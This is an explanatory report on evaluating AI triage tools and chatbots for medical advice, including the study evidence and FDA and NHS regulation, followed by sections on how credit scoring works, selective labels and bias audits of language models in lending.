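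There was also a trade-off between missing urgent cases and recommending care too early. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care for about 10% of the patients who needed it, but it recommended seeing a professional in 57% of the situations that did not yet call for one. Gemini Pro's figures were 37% and 15%. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, missed 57% of urgent cases, so medical training does not ensure that a model will catch them. One weakness of the test is that GPT-5.5 helped construct the cases and also classified the answers. The models also never received replies to their questions, so even this test did not involve a real conversation.

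Tests of later chatbots have found fewer missed emergencies, but they used different cases. In July 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues) put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three public chatbots and let them answer freely. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 11 (22%). Because there were only 50 such questions, ChatGPT-5.5's true under-triage rate on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

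OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant than in answers from older models or other physicians. The result is encouraging, and physicians are the right comparison, but OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, and the physicians judged the text of the answers, not what people did after reading them.

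### What happens when the public uses the chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied what people decided. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios to imagine experiencing at home. Participants had to choose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

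When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without an assigned chatbot chose the right action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

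Most of the models' medical knowledge failed to reach people's final answers, for two reasons. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, because people left out information or the models misinterpreted it. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the person added more later in only seven of those. Second, people did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, while 38.7% of the conditions people finally listed were correct.

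Small differences in wording could also change the advice. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Bean describes two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot advised going to the emergency room. The other left that phrase out, and the chatbot suggested aspirin and staying at home. A doctor would have asked how bad the headache was and how suddenly it came on.

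The loss was much larger for naming conditions than for choosing an action, partly because the models themselves were not very good at choosing actions. Even someone who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have chosen the right action only a little over half the time.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. When language models played the patients, they chose the right action 57.3% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would struggle with. Exam questions were no better a guide, since in several cases a model scored above 80% on the relevant questions while its users scored below 20%.

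The data date from August to October 2024, and OpenAI has pointed out that the study used an older version of ChatGPT. Today's models would surely score higher when tested alone. It is less clear whether their users would do better, because that depends on the chatbot asking for details that people leave out, and the newer models in *CARE-Bench* seldom did.

### From written cases to patients

Written cases let researchers present a dangerous illness thousands of times without endangering anyone, and change one detail while keeping the rest the same. Nobody could have discovered from ordinary use that normal blood tests made the crisis banner disappear. Written cases are also useful for disproving claims. If a chatbot under-triages the same asthma patient in 28 of 32 attempts, and the physicians are right about the urgency, its maker can't claim that it reliably recognises emergencies.

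These tests give poor estimates of how often patients will get bad advice, because the researchers choose the mix of illnesses. Suppose a chatbot misses 88% of asthma attacks like the one in the ChatGPT Health study and catches all other emergencies. It would miss 44% of emergencies if such attacks made up half of all emergencies among its users, but about 9% if they made up a tenth.

The right answer to a written case is also a matter of opinion, because there is no real patient whose later diagnosis could settle it. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate the study's psychiatric cases, two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time on average. Some of the answers these studies count as chatbot errors therefore reflect disagreement that would also arise between two doctors.

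Using real patients' records avoids some of these problems. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (2023) used the symptoms of 37 people who had come to an emergency department. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice for 41% of them and ChatGPT 4.0 for 22%, compared with 19% for the symptom checker WebMD and 14% for Ada, another symptom checker. Those chatbots are long out of date, and the researchers still judged the advice against physicians' opinions. Everyone in the study had already decided to go to hospital, whereas the people most at risk from under-triage are those who read the advice and stay at home. Finding out what happens to them requires following users after the conversation ends.

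## Clinical triage: from test results to safe use with patients

A triage tool helps patients only if its rating arrives in time, someone acts on it, and the earlier care does some good. Accuracy tests don't show whether any of this happens. Researchers can find out in five steps, each usually costing more than the one before.

| Step | What researchers do | What it can reveal that the step before cannot |
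|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the tool on old records with known outcomes | Whether it rates patients correctly at all |
| Test at another site | Repeat the test on records from hospitals that supplied no training data | Whether it learned to recognise the illness or just the habits of one hospital |
| Silent running | Feed it live patients' data but hide its output from staff | Whether the data arrive in time, and how many alerts staff would get |
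| Prospective study | Show staff the output and record what they do | Whether staff follow good advice and reject bad advice |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which patients, days or wards get the tool | Whether patients do better because of it |

Epic's sepsis model did badly at the second step. Silent running catches a different problem: archives are tidier than live records. An archive may list a blood test under 9:00, when the nurse drew the blood, even though the result only reached the hospital's computer at 10:30. A retrospective test that uses the archived time gives the model the result 90 minutes before it was available.

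Silent running is also the last chance to measure the tool's accuracy before its alerts affect patient outcomes. Once nurses start treating flagged patients early, fewer of those patients deteriorate, and some correct alerts look like false positives. But the researchers need a plan in case the hidden output flags a stroke that staff have missed.

### What staff do with the advice

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a prospective study of a language model that advised clinicians in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but it made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, most often by suggesting an unsuitable medicine or omitting a serious possible diagnosis. Clinicians followed the harmful advice, at least in part, in 59% of those cases, or about one in 22 of all encounters.

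The 59% shows how well the clinicians worked as a safeguard, which no earlier step could have measured. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result. That is reassuring for primary care, where most patients are not in immediate danger, but the same rate of bad advice could do more damage in an emergency department.

A study at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had a more favourable result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), some of whose authors work with Penda, tested a language model that acts as a safety net while clinicians see patients. Independent physicians who reviewed the clinical notes found that clinicians with access to the model made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. But when the clinics phoned patients afterwards, the researchers found no significant difference in how the patients said they were doing.

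Perhaps most of these patients would have recovered anyway, or the study was too small to detect a benefit. The notes may also have improved more than the care did, a possibility that *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) raises about its own results in eye care. Busy clinicians often write down only the next steps, and when an AI shows them a full plan, they may add things to their notes that they already meant to do.

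Prospective studies can also mislead about benefits. The sepsis alert TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and they may have been slower when the ward was overwhelmed or the patient's symptoms were confusing. Such patients might have died more often with or without an alert. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have recorded.

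### What randomised trials have found

Random assignment deals with this problem, because chance makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Few sepsis alerts have been tested this way. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies. Only three examined what happened in practice rather than accuracy alone, and only one of those three was randomised.

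That trial, at a hospital in Thailand, compared 256 sepsis patients whose care included a machine-learning alert with 318 who had standard care. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 68.4% of the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of the standard-care group, although the median wait was only four minutes shorter, at 46 minutes instead of 50. The same review describes a randomised study of 598 patients in which the median wait fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group were also alive and out of hospital for a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days, compared with 22.5 for the other group. But the system in that study also notified a pharmacist automatically, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the alert itself.

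Kshatri (2026) argues in *From AUC to Action* that emergency departments should judge sepsis alerts by whether they change care safely. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. It also cites another review, which found that the effects on care varied widely, so a hospital can't assume that its own alert will match the average.

The largest of these trials found almost no benefit. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 93,326 chest X-rays that general practitioners had requested from five NHS trusts. The AI was available throughout, and the researchers randomly selected the days on which it also moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue for a radiologist's report.

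| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The AI worked as designed, but the 13 hours it saved were about 1% of the 46 days that patients waited for a diagnosis. Most of the delay came later, when hospitals had to find room for scans and appointments. In a smaller study by some of the same researchers, a radiographer read each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a same-day CT scan, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

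The trial included only 558 people with lung cancer, so it can't exclude a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 17% shorter time to diagnosis to a 16% longer one. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to prioritise this kind of X-ray. The result doesn't show whether prioritisation helps with head scans, where waiting for the report may be the main delay in treating a patient with a bleed.

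The AI might do more good as a second reader. In 53 of the 558 cancers, the AI had flagged an X-ray that the radiologist had reported as normal. The median time to diagnosis in these cases was 106 days, compared with 38 when both had found something abnormal. But experts who reviewed 26,505 disagreements between the AI and the radiologists found nothing to act on in four out of five. Using the AI as a second reader would create a lot of extra checking, and this use needs its own trial.

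### When triage software is a medical device

A company can sell some clinical software in the US without doing any of these studies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act exempts software that meets four criteria. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets them, the software must:

- not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace
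- work from medical information of the kind clinicians normally discuss, such as symptoms and single test results
- support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it
- let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Most hospital triage tools fail at least one of these criteria. Software that looks for bleeds on head scans fails one because it analyses images. A sepsis alert fails the last criterion because, in FDA's view, someone who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. FDA also points to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which increases under time pressure.

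Urgency can therefore change the regulatory status of otherwise similar software. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that recommends conservative care or seeing a surgeon for chronic back pain, if the tool meets the other conditions, but a tool that recommends care for back pain after an accident is a device that FDA intends to oversee.

FDA's leniency towards tools that offer a single recommendation is part of a wider loosening of regulation. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA issued the January revision without asking for public comment, and that its commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation". A day later, FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). Even after a correction on 29 January, the decision-support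 guidance still lists a document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance among FDA's existing policies, so it is unclear how much clinical evidence FDA now expects.

What a company must submit depends on the device's risk and novelty. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. For many others, the company can show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Because the comparison is with an older product, a tool could pass and, like the X-ray queue, still make no difference to patients.

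### Approving updates in advance

A company normally has to submit a new application to FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If it retrains its model every few months, it may spend much of its time waiting for FDA's review. It can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises companies to describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

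Suppose the maker of a stroke alert plans to retrain it every year. The plan might require each new version to catch at least 95% of 600 strokes in testing without raising more false alarms than before. The FDA says test cases should generally come from several sites that didn't supply training data. A version that catches 96% without adding false alarms can go straight into use, but one that catches 93% can't. A version that also looks for sepsis can't either, because the plan doesn't cover sepsis.

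The plan has to limit how many times the company may attempt the test. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tests ten such versions on separate sets of cases, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. A plan like this one also repeats only the first two of the five steps. If the new version sends its alerts at a busier time of day and nurses start ignoring them, testing on the 600 stored cases will not reveal the problem.

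### The NHS safety standards

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that, in England, DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them, such as hospitals. A manufacturer must manage clinical risks from design to delivery, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* says suppliers must provide a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log before release.

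One possible hazard is that a triage tool rates a patient as non-urgent because nobody has entered their pulse. The supplier can prevent the tool from giving a rating without a pulse reading. The hospital then has to decide who will assess the patient instead, including when one nurse is covering the whole waiting room at 3 a.m.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that US healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these tools, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That argument is strong for the model itself but weaker for the setting where it is used, since an AI company that tested only its own software would never have discovered that waits for CT scans cancelled out its faster reports.

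The English standards also have weaknesses. The current versions date from 2018, and health organisations need only "have regard to" them. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to be binding, including on IT suppliers. Participants in NHS England's 2025 focus groups said that the standards lacked rules for AI and that compliance checks were too weak. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* put both standards out to public consultation until 11 September 2026.

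### The status of consumer chatbots

A chatbot that no regulator has reviewed can tell someone with chest pain whether to call an ambulance. FDA's decision-support guidance treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a device, but MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

The gap arises because the legal definition depends on what a product is intended for. Under FDA's guidance, for example, activity monitors are not medical devices if nobody specifically intends or markets them for a medical purpose. The maker of a chatbot can similarly present it as a general assistant and tell users not to rely on it for diagnosis. Such a disclaimer doesn't decide whether the chatbot is a medical device, since regulators can also consider how the company advertises it, but FDA has not said how the definition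 applies to general chatbots.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper does not specify which software functions count as devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, under the paper's approach, risk would depend on how far the software directs or takes action and on the consequences of a wrong output.

People who want general chatbots to stay outside medical device review compare them to search engines and medical encyclopaedias, which also help people decide whether to see a doctor. They add that a regulator can't sensibly test every answer from a product that changes every few months, and that companies might respond to regulation by making their chatbots refuse all health questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that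 a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, and asks FDA not to treat software that falls outside the legal definition of a device as one. Delay may do less harm than this suggests, since the 2024 chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested did no better than people's usual sources at helping them choose the right action.

The argument for review is that wrong advice does the same harm whatever the maker calls the product. The FDA oversees sepsis alerts because a trained professional may not have time to question them, and a frightened person at home is even less able to question a chatbot. The present position also gives companies a reason not to test, because a company that tests its chatbot for triage and advertises the results invites regulation, while a competitor that does no testing and prints a disclaimer may avoid it.

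The FDA can already review one function of a product without reviewing the others, which partly addresses the concern that everything would need testing. This is hard to do for a chatbot that gives recipes and advice about chest pain in the same window, but much easier for a separate health feature that accepts medical records. Such a feature is also not much like a search engine.

No rule is imminent. FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes no change in policy, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. Comments closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026) counts hundreds of them in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* One of FDA's questions was whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for close monitoring afterwards. For a chatbot, that monitoring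 would have to include users who stayed at home instead of seeking care.

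## Credit decisions: how scoring works and why its errors stay hidden

A credit model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, which lenders usually define as falling at least 90 days behind on payments within a fixed period. Many lenders still use a scorecard, a table of points simple enough to add up by hand.

### From application to decision

To build a scorecard, an analyst collects past loans with known outcomes and divides each characteristic of the borrowers into ranges, or bins. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes the usual next step, which is to give each bin a "weight of evidence":

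weight of evidence = ln(share of all repayers in the bin / share of all defaulters in the bin)

Suppose 10% of the people who repaid had missed a payment in the year before they applied, compared with 40% of those who defaulted. The weight for a recent missed payment is ln(0.10 / 0.40) = −1.39, and the weight for a clean year is ln(0.90 / 0.60) = 0.41. Logistic regression then combines the weights for all the characteristics:

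ln(odds of repayment) = a + b₁ × (first weight) + b₂ × (second weight) + …

The odds are the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting. The regression finds the values of a and b that best fit the past loans. Finally, the analyst rescales the result so that a fixed increase in points doubles the odds. In this invented scorecard, that increase is 20 points, and a score of 500 means repayment and default are equally likely.

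| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 563 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | No: +12. Yes: −40 |
| Share of credit card limit in use | Under 30%: +15. 30% to 80%: 0. Over 80%: −25 |
| Length of credit history | Over five years: +10. One to five years: 0. Under a year: −15 |

The score converts back into a probability:

probability of default = 1 / (1 + 2^((score − 500) / 20))

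An applicant with no missed payments, three years of history and a card at 85% of its limit scores 563 + 12 − 25 + 0 = 550, which means a 15% chance of default. A lender that accepts a risk of at most 10% requires a score of at least 564, so it refuses her. If she first pays the card down to half its limit, she scores 575, her estimated risk falls to 7%, and she gets the loan. These scores don't carry over to another lender's scale. Under the formula for instalment loans in *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014), a score of 400 means a 3% chance of default.

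A lender can also use the probability to set a price or a credit limit. A profit formula from Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simplifies to

expected profit = loan × [(1 + i) × (1 − p × L) − 1]

where i is the interest over the life of the loan, p is the probability of default and L is the share of the debt that the lender fails to recover after a default. On a £1,000 loan at 10% interest, with L at 60%, the applicant with a 7% risk brings in £54 on average and the one with a 15% risk brings in £1. At 20% interest, the riskier applicant would bring in £92, so the lender might offer her a dearer loan instead of refusing. The formula ignores the fact that higher payments make default more likely.

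### What machine learning and language models change

A scorecard assigns points to each characteristic separately and adds them up. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can learn that a nearly full credit card is a greater risk when the borrower has a short credit history. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) compared models on 2,000 credit card clients. A random forest was better than logistic regression at ranking defaulters as riskier than repayers, with an area under the curve of 0.79 compared with 0.73. But nobody can check the forest's decision by adding up points.

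Language models do worse on this kind of table. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.72 after seeing 12 example clients. When the researchers added the forest's prediction to the prompt, it reached 0.78, no better than the forest alone. The combination caught more defaulters, 49% compared with 37%, but it also flagged more clients as risky. In a larger test, a forest trained on data with extra defaulters caught 56% without a language model.

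Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, note that lenders do not normally use language models as standalone credit models. Lenders are more likely to use them to read payslips and bank statements and pass the facts to a conventional model.

### The applicants nobody observes

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves 600, and 30 of them (5%) default. It refuses the other 400, so it never learns whether they would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem.

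| Share of the 400 who would have defaulted | Default rate for all 1,000 | People wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 400 |
| 20% | 11% | 320 |
| 60% | 27% | 160 |
| 100% | 43% | 0 |

The lender's books show 600 loans and 30 defaults in every row. Collecting more data on approved borrowers would make the estimate of their 5% default rate more precise but would not narrow the 3% to 43% range.

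Few lenders have tested whether the applicants they reject would have repaid. Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including some that it would normally have refused. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of these borrowers defaulted, meaning they fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If that held for this group, between 73% and 84% of those it would normally have refused would have defaulted. On that estimate, most refusals were right, but about one in six to one in four refused applicants would have repaid.

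Selective labels also make a model look better than it is. Accepted applicants have already passed an earlier model's filter, so a test on them leaves out most of the risky cases a new model will face. In a simulation by the same researchers, such a test estimated that 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, when the true figure for new applicants was 21%. Most of the simulated applicants were bad risks, so the gap would be smaller for an ordinary bank.

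### Estimating the missing outcomes

Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved, usually so that the lender can add them to the training data. A common assumption is that they would have defaulted as often as accepted applicants with the same recorded details. This is reasonable if the lender made every past decision by scorecard, using only those details. It fails if staff sometimes overruled the score for reasons missing from the data, such as a court judgment for debt. It is also little help if the lender has never approved anyone with, say, three recent missed payments, because it then has no accepted applicants to compare them with.

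Some methods assume that refused applicants are riskier than their scores suggest. In parcelling, an analyst might see that accepted applicants in one score band default 10% of the time and assume 15% for refused applicants in the same band. The lender cannot confirm the extra 5 percentage points from its own data.

Kozodoi and colleagues compared these methods using loans that Monedo had approved at random. The last column shows the share of bad loans among the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

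| Method | What it assumes | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | Accepted applicants are a good enough guide | 23.9% |
| Count every refused applicant as a defaulter | None of them would have repaid | 31.4% |
| Parcelling | The analyst knows how much riskier they are | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | Accepted applicants who resemble them can stand in for them | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | A model can label those who are neither very like nor very unlike accepted applicants | 22.1% |

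The researchers' own method performed best, but it improved on doing nothing by less than two percentage points. They conclude that reject inference has modest potential and that lenders would gain more by including refused applicants when they evaluate a model. They estimate that using such an evaluation to choose the acceptance rate would raise profit by about 8%.

Lending to a few refused applicants gives much firmer evidence. Suppose the lender in the earlier example picks 40 of its 400 refused applicants at random and lends to them, and 10 default. With 95% confidence, between 13% and 41% of the 400 would have defaulted, so the default rate for all 1,000 applicants is between about 8% and 20%. The economist Laura Blattner suggests such experiments and says that some online lenders already run them, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The drawback is that ten people default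 on loans the lender expected to go badly, which is a reason to keep the test loans small.

Refused applicants' repayment of other debts is a cheaper source of evidence. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, checked whether people turned down for a mortgage later defaulted on other loans, such as car loans. This method works only for people who were able to get another loan.

### Late outcomes and a changing economy

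Mistakes on approved loans also take time to appear. If a lender counts defaults over the first 12 months, a model it trains in December 2026 can't use any loan made after December 2025. Mistakes on longer loans take even longer to appear.

The economy may change in the meantime. Suppose a recession doubles everyone's odds of default. An applicant with 564 points now has an 18% chance of default instead of 10%, and the lender would have to raise its cut-off by 20 points to keep to its old limit. Lenders run population stability tests, which compare current applicants with those in the data behind the scorecard (discussed in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023). These tests can detect a change in who applies, but they would miss this recession if similar people kept applying with similar records.

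A recovery is harder for the lender to detect than a recession. Once the lender has raised its cut-off to 584, it makes no new loans to people who score between 564 and 583, so it can't see that they have become good risks again.

### Thin credit files

A score is less reliable when the applicant's file contains little information. Suppose a lender that knew everything about two applicants would put each one's chance of default at 5%. One has ten years of repaid loans, so the model scores her as a good risk. The other has only a year-old phone contract, so the model gives him roughly the average for people with similar files, perhaps 12%, and a lender with a 10% limit refuses him.

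Blattner and Nelson studied this using US credit records for 50 million people. The area under the curve of a widely used score was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Differences in their credit files, such as fewer loans or shorter histories, explained about half the gap. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed it. In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the disparities in approval rates.

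Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about better models. For young, low-income and minority borrowers, their machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used credit score. Both findings can be true, since a better model may help people with little credit history and still predict less accurately for them than for everyone else.

Some people have too little credit history to be scored. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, corrected its estimates in 2025, and MortgagePoint's *CFPB Updates Data on Credit Invisibles* reports that seven million adults had no credit record in December 2020. Another 25.3 million had a record but no score, according to American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*.

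A refusal can keep an applicant's credit file thin. Someone who can't get a first credit card has no chance to show that they would pay it off, so the next lender sees the same empty record. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis".

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem starts with refusals. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked credit, census and tax records for over 25 million people and put more weight on early missed payments. By age 25, over 69% of Black adults had a payment at least 90 days late on their record, compared with 31% of White adults. These late payments were mostly on credit cards, student loans and other bills. Easier access to credit would lengthen young people's records but would not necessarily improve them.

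The same study shows how an average can hide individual errors. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of White borrowers fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years, so the score understated the risk for Black borrowers as a group. Yet among people who did not fall behind, Black people had started with scores 71 points lower on average than White people, so scores can still be too harsh on the members of that group who repay.

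### Tests of language models in lending

Researchers usually test language models by submitting the same application twice with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name, and comparing the decisions. This avoids the problem of selective labels, because researchers don't need to know whether the applicant would have repaid. But the test doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that refused every applicant would pass.

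In an early experiment, first released in 2024 and reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 real mortgage applications. They submitted each one with three different credit scores and with the applicant labelled as either Black or white. The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 points higher for them. Telling it to "use no bias" removed the gap in approvals and cut the gap in rates to 0.14 points. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, worried that such instructions hide a bias without removing it.

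Newer models show less bias when a name is the only clue to an applicant's demographic group. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about lending, hiring and triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 differences tested was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Appearing first in a list of candidates helped an applicant at least as much as any demographic effect the study measured. However, the study used only 12 basic profiles for each field, and its lending test could not rule out a small penalty when models ranked applicants side by side. Tripathy and Buckmann also found no gap in decisions across 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with different names.

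Small models can still treat applicants differently by neighbourhood. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) paired each of 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with many minority residents with a copy set in a mostly White area with a similar relative income. The prompt gave the percentage of minority residents. Three of four small open models refused the originals more often than the copies. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B and Hispanic areas in New York, where it refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help and sometimes widened the gap. Real lenders had refused all of these applications, so the size of the gap may not hold for ordinary applicants. Still, a bank that runs a small model on its own computers can't rely on a test that found no bias by name in a larger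 model.

A language model can also affect a credit decision that it doesn't make. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu et al., 2026) tested seven models on 188 cases in which a loan officer asks about an applicant's bank statements, such as which deposits are unusually large. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included items. Asking it again is a weak check because its mistakes were consistent. After a wrong answer on one set of documents, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the same question wrong on a second set as it was after a right answer.

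The researchers also asked the seven models which deposits could have come from abroad. The models picked out 74.0% of deposits from senders with non-English names and 15.7% of those from senders with English names. An applicant whose employer has an Arabic name might have to explain wages earned locally, and a credit model that never saw the name would still receive the mistaken flag.

### What each mistake costs

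An applicant who is wrongly refused credit can lose a home, or a car they need to get to work. They may also turn to more expensive credit. Bakker and colleagues found that groups with lower scores applied for credit more often and used payday loans more, though this doesn't prove that refusals were the cause. Errors in the interest rate are also expensive. Bowen and colleagues calculated that the higher rate GPT-4 Turbo recommended for a Black applicant with a below-average score would add about $35,700 in interest to a 30-year mortgage of $334,000.

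A borrower who is wrongly approved is left with a debt they can't repay and may lose the home that secured it. The default also goes on their credit record, where other lenders that use the same file will see it. For the lender, the £1,000 loan at 10% interest earns £100 if the borrower repays and loses £560 if they default, so one default cancels the profit from between five and six good loans.

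The lender's accounts show the £560 lost on a default, but not the £100 it would have earned from someone it wrongly refused, or anything that person lost. A manager who judges a model by its defaults will therefore tend to set too strict a cut-off. At a 10% limit, this lender turns away people with a 12% risk of default, who would have earned it £21 each on average.

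## Credit decisions: giving reasons, testing for discrimination and independent validation

A lender's accounts don't show which refusals were mistakes, but a refused applicant can sometimes spot one if the lender gives its reasons. US lenders must do this in an adverse action notice, a statement of the specific reasons for refusing credit or worsening its terms. Suppose a credit file lists a missed payment that belongs to someone else with the same name. The applicant could spot the error and have it corrected if the notice cited the missed payment, but not if it cited only a low score.

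The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and from Regulation B, the detailed rules under it. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to tell applicants that their score was too low. The official interpretation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The notice doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

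### How a lender picks the reasons

To give reasons for a credit decision, a lender usually compares the applicant with a reference profile, divides the difference in score among the applicant's characteristics, and reports the characteristics that account for the largest shortfalls.

For example, the scorecard from the previous section has a pass mark of 564. An applicant with no missed payments, a credit card at half its limit and six months of credit history scores 563 + 12 + 0 − 15 = 560, so the lender refuses her. The table compares her with the average applicant and with the average of those who only just passed. Both averages are invented.

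| Characteristic | Her points | All applicants | Her difference | Just passed | Her difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +12 | +2 | +10 | +12 | 0 |
| Share of card limit in use | 0 | −2 | +2 | +9 | −9 |
| Length of credit history | −15 | +3 | −18 | −9 | −6 |
| Total score | 560 | 566 | −6 | 575 | −15 |

Her only shortfall is her short history when she is compared with all applicants, but her main shortfall is her card balance when she is compared with people who barely passed. A notice giving either reason would be true, since a full year of history or a card balance below 30% of the limit would each have added 15 points and got her the loan. But only the second notice would mention the card balance, which she may be able to pay down this month. The official interpretation allows lenders to use either comparison, so two lenders with the same scorecard can lawfully give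 her different reasons.

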